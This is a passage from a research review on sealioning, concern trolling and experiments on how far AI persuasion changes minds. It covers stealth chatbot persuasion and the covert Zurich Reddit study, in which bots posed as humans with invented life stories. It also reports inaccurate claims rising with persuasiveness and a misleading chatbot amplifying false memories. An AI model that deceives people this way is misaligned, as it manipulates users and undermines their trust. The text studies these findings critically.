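In *Effective Ways of Casting Doubt?*, Schrijver, Roth and colleagues (2025) gave 1,606 people in the Netherlands an invented news story in which a fictional member of parliament responded to a university's report on nitrogen pollution. The politician either supported the report, called it false, or attacked it through questions and suggestions. Neither attack had a detectable effect on whether readers believed the report's finding. Calling the report false lowered the politician's credibility by 0.79 points on a seven-point scale, while questioning it lowered it by 0.14 points, too little to distinguish from no loss. The most right-wing, the most populist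 and the least educated readers found the politician more credible for attacking the report in either way.

Readers' prior opinions probably explain some of the difference between these experiments. The Americans had barely heard of the Zika theory, whereas the nitrogen dispute was widely covered in the Dutch news and voter fraud was a familiar accusation in the United States after 2020. If so, a question about who owns the land beside a bus lane may do more harm than one about a national controversy, because local readers have no opinion on it yet. The Dutch result also helps explain why someone would insinuate even though an open accusation persuades more people, since the person asking the question keeps their reputation.

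Questions can put readers off, though. The Engaging News Project tested headlines on 2,057 American adults in January 2016. According to *Readers perceive question-based headlines more negatively, study shows*, people reacted worse to headlines phrased as questions than to ordinary ones, and expected less of the stories. The headlines were clickbait, so the experiment measured irritation with a publisher, not harm to a person whom a question accuses.

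### False supporters

The best-known concern trolls are the ones who got caught. Charles Bass's policy director posted as "IndyNH" and "IndieNH". According to *House Aide Resigns Over Fake Blog Posts*, he scoffed at a poll that had Bass level with his Democratic opponent, Paul Hodes. Hodes won the seat that November, but this doesn't prove that the posts failed. Bloggers had exposed them by then, and nobody knows whether any donor had already taken the aide's advice to give elsewhere.

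In the same election season, someone claiming to be "an ardent Democrat" wrote on blogs about being troubled by the business dealings of Robert Menendez, a Democratic senator. The founder of the liberal blog Blue Jersey said he had traced such posts to the press secretary of Menendez's Republican opponent. She dismissed the claim as "nonsense", according to the New York Times' *A Kean aide denies a hand in blog hits on Menendez* (2006). In the *Time* column *Fighting Dirty on the Net*, Cox says the tactic appeals because people take criticism most seriously when it comes from someone they agree with. That is plausible, but neither case includes a measure of whether readers lost heart. The disguise also failed in both cases, and a concern troll who went undetected would not have made the news.

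A larger operation did get its personas accepted. Arif, Stewart and Starbird (2018), in *Acting the Part*, analysed around 250,000 tweets from 2015 and 2016 to see how the Internet Research Agency had joined arguments about the Black Lives Matter movement and police shootings. According to a summary by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, the agency's staff had created some personas that supported the movement and others that were hostile to it. The researchers mapped who retweeted whom and found the agency's accounts embedded in both camps, whose members were passing on their posts.

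Unlike Bass's aide, who wanted his supposed allies to give up, these personas mostly played to what each camp already felt, so they were not concern trolls in the strict sense. But the agency's employees did pass as members of each camp, even though they worked from another country and had no language model to supply the slang. This suggests that an operator with paid staff can win some of the trust a concern troll needs, at least on Twitter, though retweeting someone requires much less trust than taking their advice about strategy.

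Retweets also don't show that anybody changed their mind. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) looked for such changes by testing whether exposure to the agency's accounts was related to people's attitudes and voting in the 2016 election. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues drew on this study when they reported no detectable effect and said that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure.

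With exposure that concentrated, most users saw very few of the posts. Suppose that 10,000 users saw the agency's posts 100,000 times in total. The top 100 users would account for 70,000 of those views, or 700 each, while the other 9,900 would see about three posts each. Three tweets from strangers, in months of election news, would be unlikely to change many votes.

The study is therefore good evidence that the campaign didn't sway a mass audience, and it supports the attention view. It is weaker evidence about the few people who saw hundreds of posts, because a small group can change a lot without shifting the average much. It also doesn't settle whether activists began to distrust one another, which is the harm that the exhaustion view predicts and that a concern troll wants.

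### Changing the subject and spoiling the mood

Observers have long suspected the Chinese government of hiring as many as two million people, known as the "50c party", to post as ordinary citizens. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) concludes that these people avoid arguments, though most journalists and activists had believed that they argued the government's side. Most of the posts cheer for China, the Communist Party's revolutionary history or other symbols of the regime. The researchers infer that the goal is to distract the public and change the subject.

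Privacy International's *Chinese government social media programme seeks to distract the public* gives their estimate as up to 448 million posts a year. At 44 cents each, Musser's average for a post in an influence operation, that would cost about $197 million. The Chinese government may well pay less, but a large state can afford to flood a discussion with posts written by people. Cheap text should make more difference to people like Graham, who could never have hired a staff. The content of the posts is evidence of what the government was trying to do, but it doesn't show whether readers were distracted.

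There is better evidence that bad comments encourage more of the same. *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that simulated an online discussion. People were more likely to write troll comments if they were in a bad mood or had seen other people's troll comments, and the two together doubled the probability. In the paper's analysis of a large news discussion community over time, a person's mood and the state of the discussion explained trolling better than the person's own history of trolling.

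This finding applies to Ines as well as Graham. If an hour of answering him puts her in a bad mood, she is more likely to write something hostile, which the next readers of the thread will then see. One sea lion could start a quarrel among sincere people this way. This is only a guess, because the researchers studied openly antisocial comments and Graham's are polite. But the experiment does show that a moderator can't assume the people misbehaving in a ruined thread are the ones who set out to ruin it.

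Civil discussions can also contain early signs of trouble. *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018) compares Wikipedia discussions that later turned hostile with discussions that stayed on track, using only the first two comments of each. Direct questions, and sentences beginning with "you", were both significantly more common at the start of the discussions that went wrong (p < 0.001 for each). The comparison uses the log-odds ratio,

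log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] − log[*q*/(1 − *q*)],

where *p* is the share of derailed discussions that open with, say, a direct question, and *q* is the share of the others that do. A value of zero means that the feature is equally common in both groups. With invented shares of 30% and 20%, the value would be about 0.54.

This pattern is a correlation, and people may ask blunt questions because they are already annoyed, so it is not clear evidence against Graham, even though "Do you have a source for that?" is a direct question. In the 608 discussions that the eventual attacker had started, both people tended to write directly, so bluntness does not identify the aggressor. A moderator who removed every direct question would mostly silence people who wanted an answer.

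### The missing study of sealioning

A web search found no controlled study of sealioning itself, although a specialist database may contain one. Claeys argues philosophically from cases, and the rest of the evidence comes from research on other topics.

The closest evidence on how the tactics affect their target is Swann and colleagues' work on people who answer leading questions. These people cooperate, as the 97% figure suggests, and doing so can briefly change how they see themselves. In another study the researchers describe, people who had just answered ten questions about their shyness rated themselves as more introverted than people who had answered ten about their sociability. The difference disappeared within several days. This work makes it more believable that Graham could steer Ines into defending claims about shop takings that she never made. It doesn't show how tired or discouraged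 she would be, because each person had one short interview with someone who accepted their answers.

Onlookers might take Graham's repeated requests as a sign that Ines has no evidence, just as the students took slanted questions as a sign that the interviewer knew something. Clayman's work suggests that they would also look for a reason if she stopped replying. But the target in those two cases had not already given a good answer that the questioner was ignoring. An onlooker who scrolled up and found Ines's two links might turn against Graham instead, but no one has measured how many onlookers scroll up.

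Researchers could test sealioning directly without much difficulty. They could ask volunteers to defend a factual claim on a mock forum and randomly assign each one to a questioner. Half the questioners would ask for evidence, acknowledge it and move on. The other half would be just as polite but would ignore each answer and ask for something else. The researchers could then record how long each volunteer spent replying, how curt the last reply was, whether the volunteer came back the next day and how many later comments were still about the original claim. A separate group could read the threads and judge who had been more reasonable.

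The experiment would be more useful with a third set of questioners, who sincerely wanted to know but asked as persistently as the sea lions. If the volunteers tired of them just as quickly, the result would support Claeys's view that a questioner can do this harm without malice, and moderators would have a reason to limit persistent questioning without guessing at motives. The experiment would have trouble showing how soon people give up, because paid volunteers have a reason to keep answering that Ines doesn't have.

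## How far AI argument changes minds

Researchers have tested how well language models persuade tens of thousands of people, mostly by having a model argue openly for a position with one person at a time. In these experiments, models shift opinions by several points on a 100-point scale, and recent models are more persuasive than champion debaters, largely because they make more factual claims than a person has time to type. The effect is far smaller when people are using a chatbot for their own purposes, and few of the experiments resemble sealioning or concern trolling.

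### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model can turn people against the bus lane. They ask each volunteer to rate the statement "The council should scrap the bus lane" from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree). A computer then sends some volunteers, chosen at random, to a model with instructions to argue for scrapping it. The others form the control group and chat with a model about something unrelated, such as recycling. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. If both groups started at 40, and the first finished at 52 and the control group at 42, the effect would be

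52 − 42 = 10 percentage points (pp).

The control group accounts for the drift in people's answers when they are asked the same question twice. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the conversation is the most likely cause of any remaining difference between them. An effect of 10 percentage points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way, not necessarily that one person in ten changed sides.

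Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, object that before-and-after ratings miss what people think of the chatbot. They reread transcripts from an experiment in which a model argued against people's conspiracy theories, and found that some participants had dismissed it as gullible. One complained that it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows". Ratings would miss even more of a sea lion's effect. If Graham drove Ines off the forum without changing her opinion of the bus lane, an experiment that relied on ratings would record no effect.

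### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran this kind of experiment on 76,977 British adults, using 19 models and 707 political issues, to find out what makes one model more persuasive than another. Participants had to stay for only two exchanges, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes.

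A model's size mattered less to its persuasiveness than its post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text. Using ten times more computing power in the original training added about 1.6 percentage points to the persuasive effect. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size, but had different post-training, were 3.5 percentage points apart.

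The researchers also tried their own post-training. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. The first model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the software sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 to 9 percentage points, matching the older of the two GPT-4o versions. An operator can therefore create a persuasive persona without using a leading developer's model or being subject to that developer's safeguards.

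Models were also more persuasive when the prompt told them to concentrate on facts and evidence. They then moved people's views by 10.6 percentage points, 27% more than the 8.3 points they achieved when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added only about 0.4 points, which suggests that tailoring personas to their readers would add little.

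A "fact" here is anything a fact-checker could look up, true or not. An automated checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, rated 81% of 466,769 claims accurate. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. The facts-and-evidence prompt cut the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims to 62%, from 78% with other prompts. With the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training, the researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 percentage points, or 26.5 among people who had started out opposed. With this combination, the AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

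The falsehoods were probably a by-product of the volume of claims. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. When the team told one model to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive. But the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying persuades.

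Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to move. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment published in *Nature* in which a model argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election. Three rounds of messages shifted support by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, more than the average political advertisement does, and about a third of the shift remained a month later. The effect passed ten points on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, a subject people had presumably thought about less than they had about Trump. The models were told to stick to facts, but according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in the United States, Canada and Poland.

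### Against champion debaters

A model can persuade people without being any better at it than Graham. The early evidence suggested a draw. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that had compared AI with human persuaders. They used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

*g* = (mean for AI − mean for humans) / standard deviation,

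with a correction for small samples. The result was 0.02, a fiftieth of a standard deviation and indistinguishable from zero. However, their search ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In seven of them, people read a single message instead of having a conversation. The average describes models that are now several generations old.

Newer models do better. In a 2026 study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Their human opponents included 56 elite debaters, all of whom had at least reached the semi-finals of a major international competition and four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000, but the AI still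 beat them by 4.6 percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours' practice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week ahead | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours' research | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 16 hours' research in all | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

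During the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. So the researchers also tested the AI at human length and speed, with replies of about 55 words that took about 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

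The researchers attribute the AI's persuasiveness to the number of claims it made. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones, as the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

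The coached debaters don't fit this explanation very well. Coaching raised their count by about 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies a total between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims and did no better, so the debaters must have persuaded people more per claim. The experiment also restricted length and speed together, so it can't show whether length or speed mattered more.

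When the researchers went back to 2,782 participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, which had been 7.3 points.

### Short replies and buried opponents

A forum reply is usually closer to 54 words than to 294. The study's participants were paid to take part, whereas people reading about a bus lane can scroll past an essay. A model that kept its comments short would lose its lead over champion debaters, but Ines is unlikely to be arguing with a champion. Even at 55 words a reply, the AI did as well as the coached debaters, who had about twice the effect of random members of the public.

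Speed should also matter less in a forum. The experiment's software stopped people from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply, whereas Graham can take all evening over a comment and paste in whatever he used last week. But an operator with several accounts could post 37 claims as a series of short comments from different personas. Readers might find these more convincing than one long reply because the claims would seem to come from several people, or they might not read them all. The experiment can't show which, because it paired one AI with one person.

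For Ines, the number of claims is a problem even if nobody believes them. Debaters call burying an opponent in claims a Gish gallop, after the creationist Duane Gish. The unrestricted AI made nearly six claims per reply, and the restricted one about two. If Ines needs ten minutes to check and answer a claim, one long reply takes up almost her whole free hour, as do three short ones. The people in the experiments did not have this burden because nobody expected them to rebut anything. Limiting a model's replies to human length removes its advantage in persuasion but still leaves Ines with more work than she can do.

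None of this applies directly to a sea lion, who makes hardly any claims and leaves the supplying of facts to the target.

### Persuasion without an appointment

Tadepalli objects that participants in such experiments have already agreed to a long conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who had not. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided the users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups had a single,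 openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), while the single overt conversation moved it by 0.36 SD. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with stealth persuasion, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and by 21 points with the overt conversation.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. This was after the researchers, worried by the low numbers, had added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who met at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from those people, its size among them was

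0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD,

which is still only about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. The arguments were also thin. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, against 212 in the overt chat. Even this much had a cost, because the stealth group was slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to go on using it.

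This is the best evidence so far for the attention view, but it comes from a personal assistant, not a stranger replying in a forum. An assistant has to wait for its user to mention money or work. An operator's script would find an opening much more easily, because it can search for threads where people are already arguing about the bus lane. It can also return to the subject any number of times, whereas the assistant could raise basic income at most once in a relevant session. But the assistant had advantages that a forum account with no history lacks, including a month to become familiar and, for many users, notes on their preferences from the AI they had used before. A covert experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran on the Reddit forum r/changemyview comes closer to Graham's situation.

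### Honest argument and hidden aims

A model can change someone's mind without arguing in bad faith. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with six models that had no instructions to persuade anyone. About 44% of those who discussed the proposals with a model said the conversation had changed their views. The average shifts tended to match those in earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens heard from experts and discussed the same proposals in small groups. However, opinions moved slightly further apart after the AI conversations, while the polls had brought them closer together.

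Other researchers built some deception into the task. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), models tried to get people to sign real British petitions and were instructed not to reveal this aim. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), models and paid humans tried to steer people towards right or wrong answers in a quiz. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), a chatbot asked misleading questions to people who had watched a film of a robbery.

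| Experiment | The AI's task | What it hid or falsified |
|---|---|---|
| Election study in *Nature* | Argue for a candidate with facts | Nothing; participants expected persuasion |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Argue for a political position | Facts, in one group only |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Argue for a position with facts | Whether it was a person |
| *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* | Get a petition signed | Its aim |
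| Velez and colleagues, stealth group | Argue against the user's opinion | Its aim |
| Liu and colleagues | Steer people to an answer | The right answer, when promoting a wrong one |
| Chan and colleagues | Question witnesses | Details assumed in five questions |

The best-known results, including the lead over champion debaters, come from fairly open argument. They show how persuasively a model can argue a case, but not whether deception would make it more persuasive. Comparing the stealth and overt groups in the basic income experiment doesn't answer that question either, because the overt conversation was also longer and stayed on the subject.

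Posing as a person probably doesn't reduce a model's influence much. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that these dialogues reduce belief even when people think they are talking to a human. Seeming partisan reduces a model's influence more. ChatGPT was less persuasive about economic misconceptions when people thought it had a political bias, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. A concern troll avoids this suspicion by posing as a supporter, but the experiment did not test that disguise.

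### Persuading by asking

None of the experiments in the table tests sealioning, in which the AI would keep demanding evidence while ignoring the answers. A few results offer some evidence on whether a model can persuade people by asking questions.

Most of the evidence suggests that asking questions is not an especially effective way to persuade. One prompt in the 2025 experiment told models to use deep canvassing, which means asking open questions and listening without judging. Models given this prompt were less persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive. Among the human persuaders in the 2026 study, those who relied on stories, shared values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts.

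*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports contrary evidence. In its debates between people and models, a change of stance accompanied 83% of the model's prompts to consider real organisations or sources, compared with 50% of its logical appeals. But this analysis covers only participants who eventually changed their minds, and the researchers did not assign the tactics at random. Inviting people to think about a source is also much friendlier than asking Ines for a third source.

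The witness experiment comes closest to testing insinuating questions. Chan and colleagues showed 200 people a silent film of an armed robbery, then asked most of them 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which were misleading. One misleading question was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. Like the question about who owns the land along the bus route, it presents its claim as an assumption.

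People who answered these questions on a form later had false memories on 21.6% of the five points, compared with 10.8% for people who had skipped the questions. A chatbot that only read out the questions produced 26.8%, not reliably more than the form. A chatbot that also used a language model to respond to each answer produced 36.4%, and the false memories were still present a week later. But the researchers had told this chatbot to agree with people's answers and elaborate on them, so it praised witnesses who said they remembered a car that had never existed.

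Most of the language model's added effect seems to have come from confirming mistakes, which a sealioning troll would never do. A bot that was "just asking questions" could easily confirm them by thanking each suspicious reader for a good point about the councillor. The participants also had a memory to distort and believed they were helping an AI police interviewer. Forum users reading about the land have less reason to cooperate, but many of them lack the knowledge to check the suggestion.

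### Readers who only watch

Most people who see Graham's exchange with Ines will only read it, but most of the experiments measure the effect on the person in the conversation. The closest evidence on readers comes from tests in which people read a message and don't reply. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, found in three experiments with 4,829 people that reading AI-written messages shifted opinions even on divisive policies such as a ban on assault weapons.

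The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues directly compared talking with a model to reading a message from it. A conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 percentage points, or 41%, more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, which implies an effect of about 7 points for the message alone. With GPT-4.5 the conversation's advantage was 52%, so reading the message had roughly two-thirds of the effect of taking part in a conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for conversation. If that finding is right, silent readers are about as easy to persuade as participants.

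Those readers saw only one side, but a thread normally has at least two. *Supporting Perspective Acquisition and Opinion Formation on Societal Issues* (2026) comes closer to a thread because its participants watched AI-generated debates, performed as Japanese rap battles. They changed their stance in 63 of 120 cases, usually by a small step, and all 21 "undecided" answers became opinions. However, only six people took part, and both rappers argued for a position, whereas an onlooker in the bus lane thread would see one side make a case and the other ask a string of questions about it.

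## The covert AI debaters on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had language models argue with Reddit users who thought they were talking to other people. Unlike most volunteers in persuasion experiments, these users did not know they were in one. By the researchers' own measure, the models' comments changed minds three to six times as often as human comments did. The real gap is probably smaller, and some of it may come from lying, because the researchers let the models invent life stories. The researchers never published the study, but their draft and most of the comments are public.

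### Three ways of writing a comment

r/changemyview has about 3.8 million members. A user posts an opinion, for example that schools should pay more to teachers of hard-to-staff subjects, and others try to argue the user out of it. Anyone who replies directly to the post must challenge some part of the opinion. If a comment makes the poster reconsider, the poster awards its author a delta, which does not require switching sides. In an exchange that the Zurich team reproduced in its draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, a poster gave one to a commenter for raising factors the poster had previously ignored.

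The team's software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received a profile of the poster, which another model had inferred from up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments. The "community aligned" condition used a version of GPT-4o further trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the software produced 16 drafts and had a model judge them in a knockout tournament. One of the team's accounts posted the winning draft at least ten minutes later. The models' built-in safeguards did not prevent the study.

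| Condition | What the models knew about the poster | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post, plus guessed gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community aligned | The post | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human comments | Varied | 3% | 2–3% |

Profiling the posters, which later caused much of the outrage, barely made the comments more persuasive. The one-point difference between the personalised and generic comments could easily be chance, and personal information also added very little in the British experiment by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. The model trained to write like the forum's successful commenters did worst, so matching the forum's style does not seem to explain the deltas the AI comments won.

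The experiment addresses only part of Tadepalli's complaint that persuasion studies are too easy. The forum's users weren't paid to listen and could ignore any comment. But they had come to ask for counterarguments, which made them a more willing audience than, for example, someone who posts to win support for a bus lane.

### Why the total is lower

The team later told the forum's users that its accounts had posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives the same figures. They imply a success rate of

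137 / 1,783 = 7.7%,

less than half the rate in either of the two better conditions.

Both figures can be right because they describe different sets of comments. The team had commented on 1,061 posts by the time it wrote its draft, but it discarded every post that was later deleted and analysed the remaining 478. If the three conditions were about the same size, those 478 comments earned around 70 deltas, or 15%, and the other 1,305 comments earned about 67, or 5%.

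Some of those 1,305 comments were on the deleted posts, whose posters had less opportunity to award a delta. More than 700 were not on any of the 1,061 posts. Many of these were probably later comments, since the experiment was still running when the team wrote the draft. Some may have been on other forums. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed an archive that includes comments from five forums. Reddit had also restricted many of the accounts, and a poster cannot give a delta to a comment that Reddit has hidden.

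Dropping the deleted posts explains the totals, but it is also a problem for the study. Kevin Munger, who has run online field experiments for nearly a decade, calls it a classic case of post-treatment bias in *do not worry about ethical implications*. This bias arises when researchers choose which cases to count based on a later event that the treatment may have affected. Suppose that bots comment on 100 posts and ten of the posters award a delta. If 50 of the other 90 then delete their posts, perhaps because they disliked the replies, the success rate among the remaining posts is 20%, twice the true rate.

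The team's own figures are evidence against Munger's view that this could explain the whole effect. Even if none of the 583 discarded posts would have earned a delta, the bots' rate would be about 70 / 1,061, or 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate of 2.7%. If the team also left deleted posts out of the human figure, the true human rate could be even lower. So dropping the deleted posts could have inflated the bots' advantage from a bit over twofold to about fivefold, but it could not have produced the whole advantage.

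### Compared with which humans?

The human rate comes from observation. The team counted how often the forum's users earned deltas with their direct replies, and those users chose which posts to answer and how hard to try. The team randomly assigned posts only to its three kinds of AI comment, so it could compare those fairly with each other, at least until it dropped the deleted posts.

The counting rule favored human commenters, because a human reply counted as a success if the poster awarded a delta anywhere in the conversation beneath it, even to someone else. The team also reports that its results held after it adjusted for how soon each comment followed the post, which matters because early comments are more likely to be read.

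Differences in effort are harder to adjust for. Each AI comment was chosen over 15 other drafts, and the median length in Jaidka and Ahmed's archive is 226 words. The human average includes every one-line objection. In later work with champion debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI lost its lead when it had to write at human length and speed, and these bots had no such length limit. The forum comparison therefore shows that long, selected AI comments beat the average comment from a crowd that mostly puts in little effort. This is still useful, since an operator would be adding bots to that same crowd.

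To find stronger opponents, the team compared the bots with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The personalised comments ranked in the 99th percentile of these users, and in the 98th percentile of "experts", who had already earned at least 30 deltas before that year. The team wrote that this was approaching thresholds that experts link to existential risk from AI. Munger calls the ranking "completely meaningless" because it does not control for effort or truth. The criticism about effort is too harsh, since people with 30 deltas have presumably put in some effort, but even they write casual comments that lower their averages.

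The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) points out that the comparison also assumes nobody else on the forum was using AI to improve their arguments. No one can be sure of that, and if some people were, the human rate reflects a little AI assistance too.

### The advantage of lying

The bigger difference between the two groups is truthfulness. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes one of the team's planned prompts. It prohibited lying about facts and real events but allowed the model to "make up a persona" and describe invented experiences as its own. The models often did this. One account, arguing about immigration, invented a Hispanic wife, her parents' journey from El Salvador, the year her father received amnesty and the voting habits of her relatives.

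According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, other accounts claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. The Decoder reports that another claimed to be a former surrogate mother and argued against banning paid surrogacy.

Willison was at first mainly angry about the deception. Two days later he also questioned the science, because the study might show only that debaters who can invent personal stories, whether people or machines, do better than those who have to stick to their own lives. An honest commenter can discuss paid surrogacy from experience only if they have been a surrogate, while a bot can claim to have been a surrogate in one thread and a surgeon in the next.

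Willison's explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't test it because none of the three AI conditions had a truthful comparison group. A fourth group of bots that weren't allowed to invent a past would have provided one. A group of people who were allowed to lie would also have helped test the explanation. Someone could still match the released comments to their deltas and check whether those with invented experience earned more. This would be weaker evidence, since the models probably told personal stories more often on some subjects than on others.

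*I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) offers a partial answer. Dönmez and Falenska took 100 posts written on the same forum before 2016, when no language model could have written the replies. For each post, they paired a human comment that had won a delta with one by GPT-3.5, a much older model than those in the Zurich study. The prompt contained only the post and a request to change the poster's view in one attempt, with no invitation to make up a persona. Three paid crowdworkers in the United States read each pair and chose the comment they thought more likely to change the poster's mind. The majority chose the model's comment in 83% of cases.

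The human opponents here were tougher than in Zurich because each had already persuaded a poster, yet the model still won. This suggests that a model can look more persuasive than a person even without permission to lie. But the crowdworkers were guessing how someone else would react, and the real posters had found the losing comments convincing. The 83% is a share of pairs, so it isn't comparable with an 18% delta rate.

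The crowdworkers may also have preferred the models' comments because they were polite. Nearly all of them expressed trust in the poster, often by opening with a phrase such as "I understand your perspective", which successful human comments seldom did. Successful human comments shared knowledge and pointed to common ground more than unsuccessful ones, and the models did both less. However, Dönmez and Falenska found that the preference for the model was much the same whether comments relied on trust or on knowledge, though they did not hold length or topic constant.

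The crowdworkers are a better guide for Ines than the posters in one respect, because they were reading someone else's argument, like the neighbours who follow her thread without joining in. A majority of them agreed with 92 of the 100 model comments and only 66 of the human ones. If those neighbours respond similarly, an AI commenter could persuade them even when it fails to persuade her.

### What the comments contained

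After the experiment became public, Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release an archive of the AI comments. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of these comments, from 33 accounts. They used another model, Llama 3.3, to label the comments for claims of identity, kinds of authority, and agreement or disagreement with the poster, and compared the results with earlier studies of human comments on the forum.

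| Feature | AI comments | Human comments in earlier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement or correction | 93% | About as common as agreement |
| Concession or partial agreement | 73% | About as common as disagreement |
| Outside authority, such as research or a law | 75% | Rarer than personal experience |
| Authority from personal experience | 65% | The commonest kind, though most comments claimed no authority |
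| An identity claimed by the commenter | 43% | No figure given |

According to Jaidka and Ahmed, people on the forum mostly argue without claiming any authority, and when they do claim it, they tend to draw on their own lives. The bots claimed authority in nearly every comment and cited outside sources even more often than personal experience. They also disagreed far more often than people did.

The finding on disagreement needs the most care, because a direct reply on r/changemyview must challenge the poster, so the 93% figure may largely reflect the forum's rules. Replies further down a thread don't have to challenge the poster. If the earlier human studies included those replies, they would show more agreement for that reason alone. Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the bots with people in the same threads, and they name this as a priority for future work.

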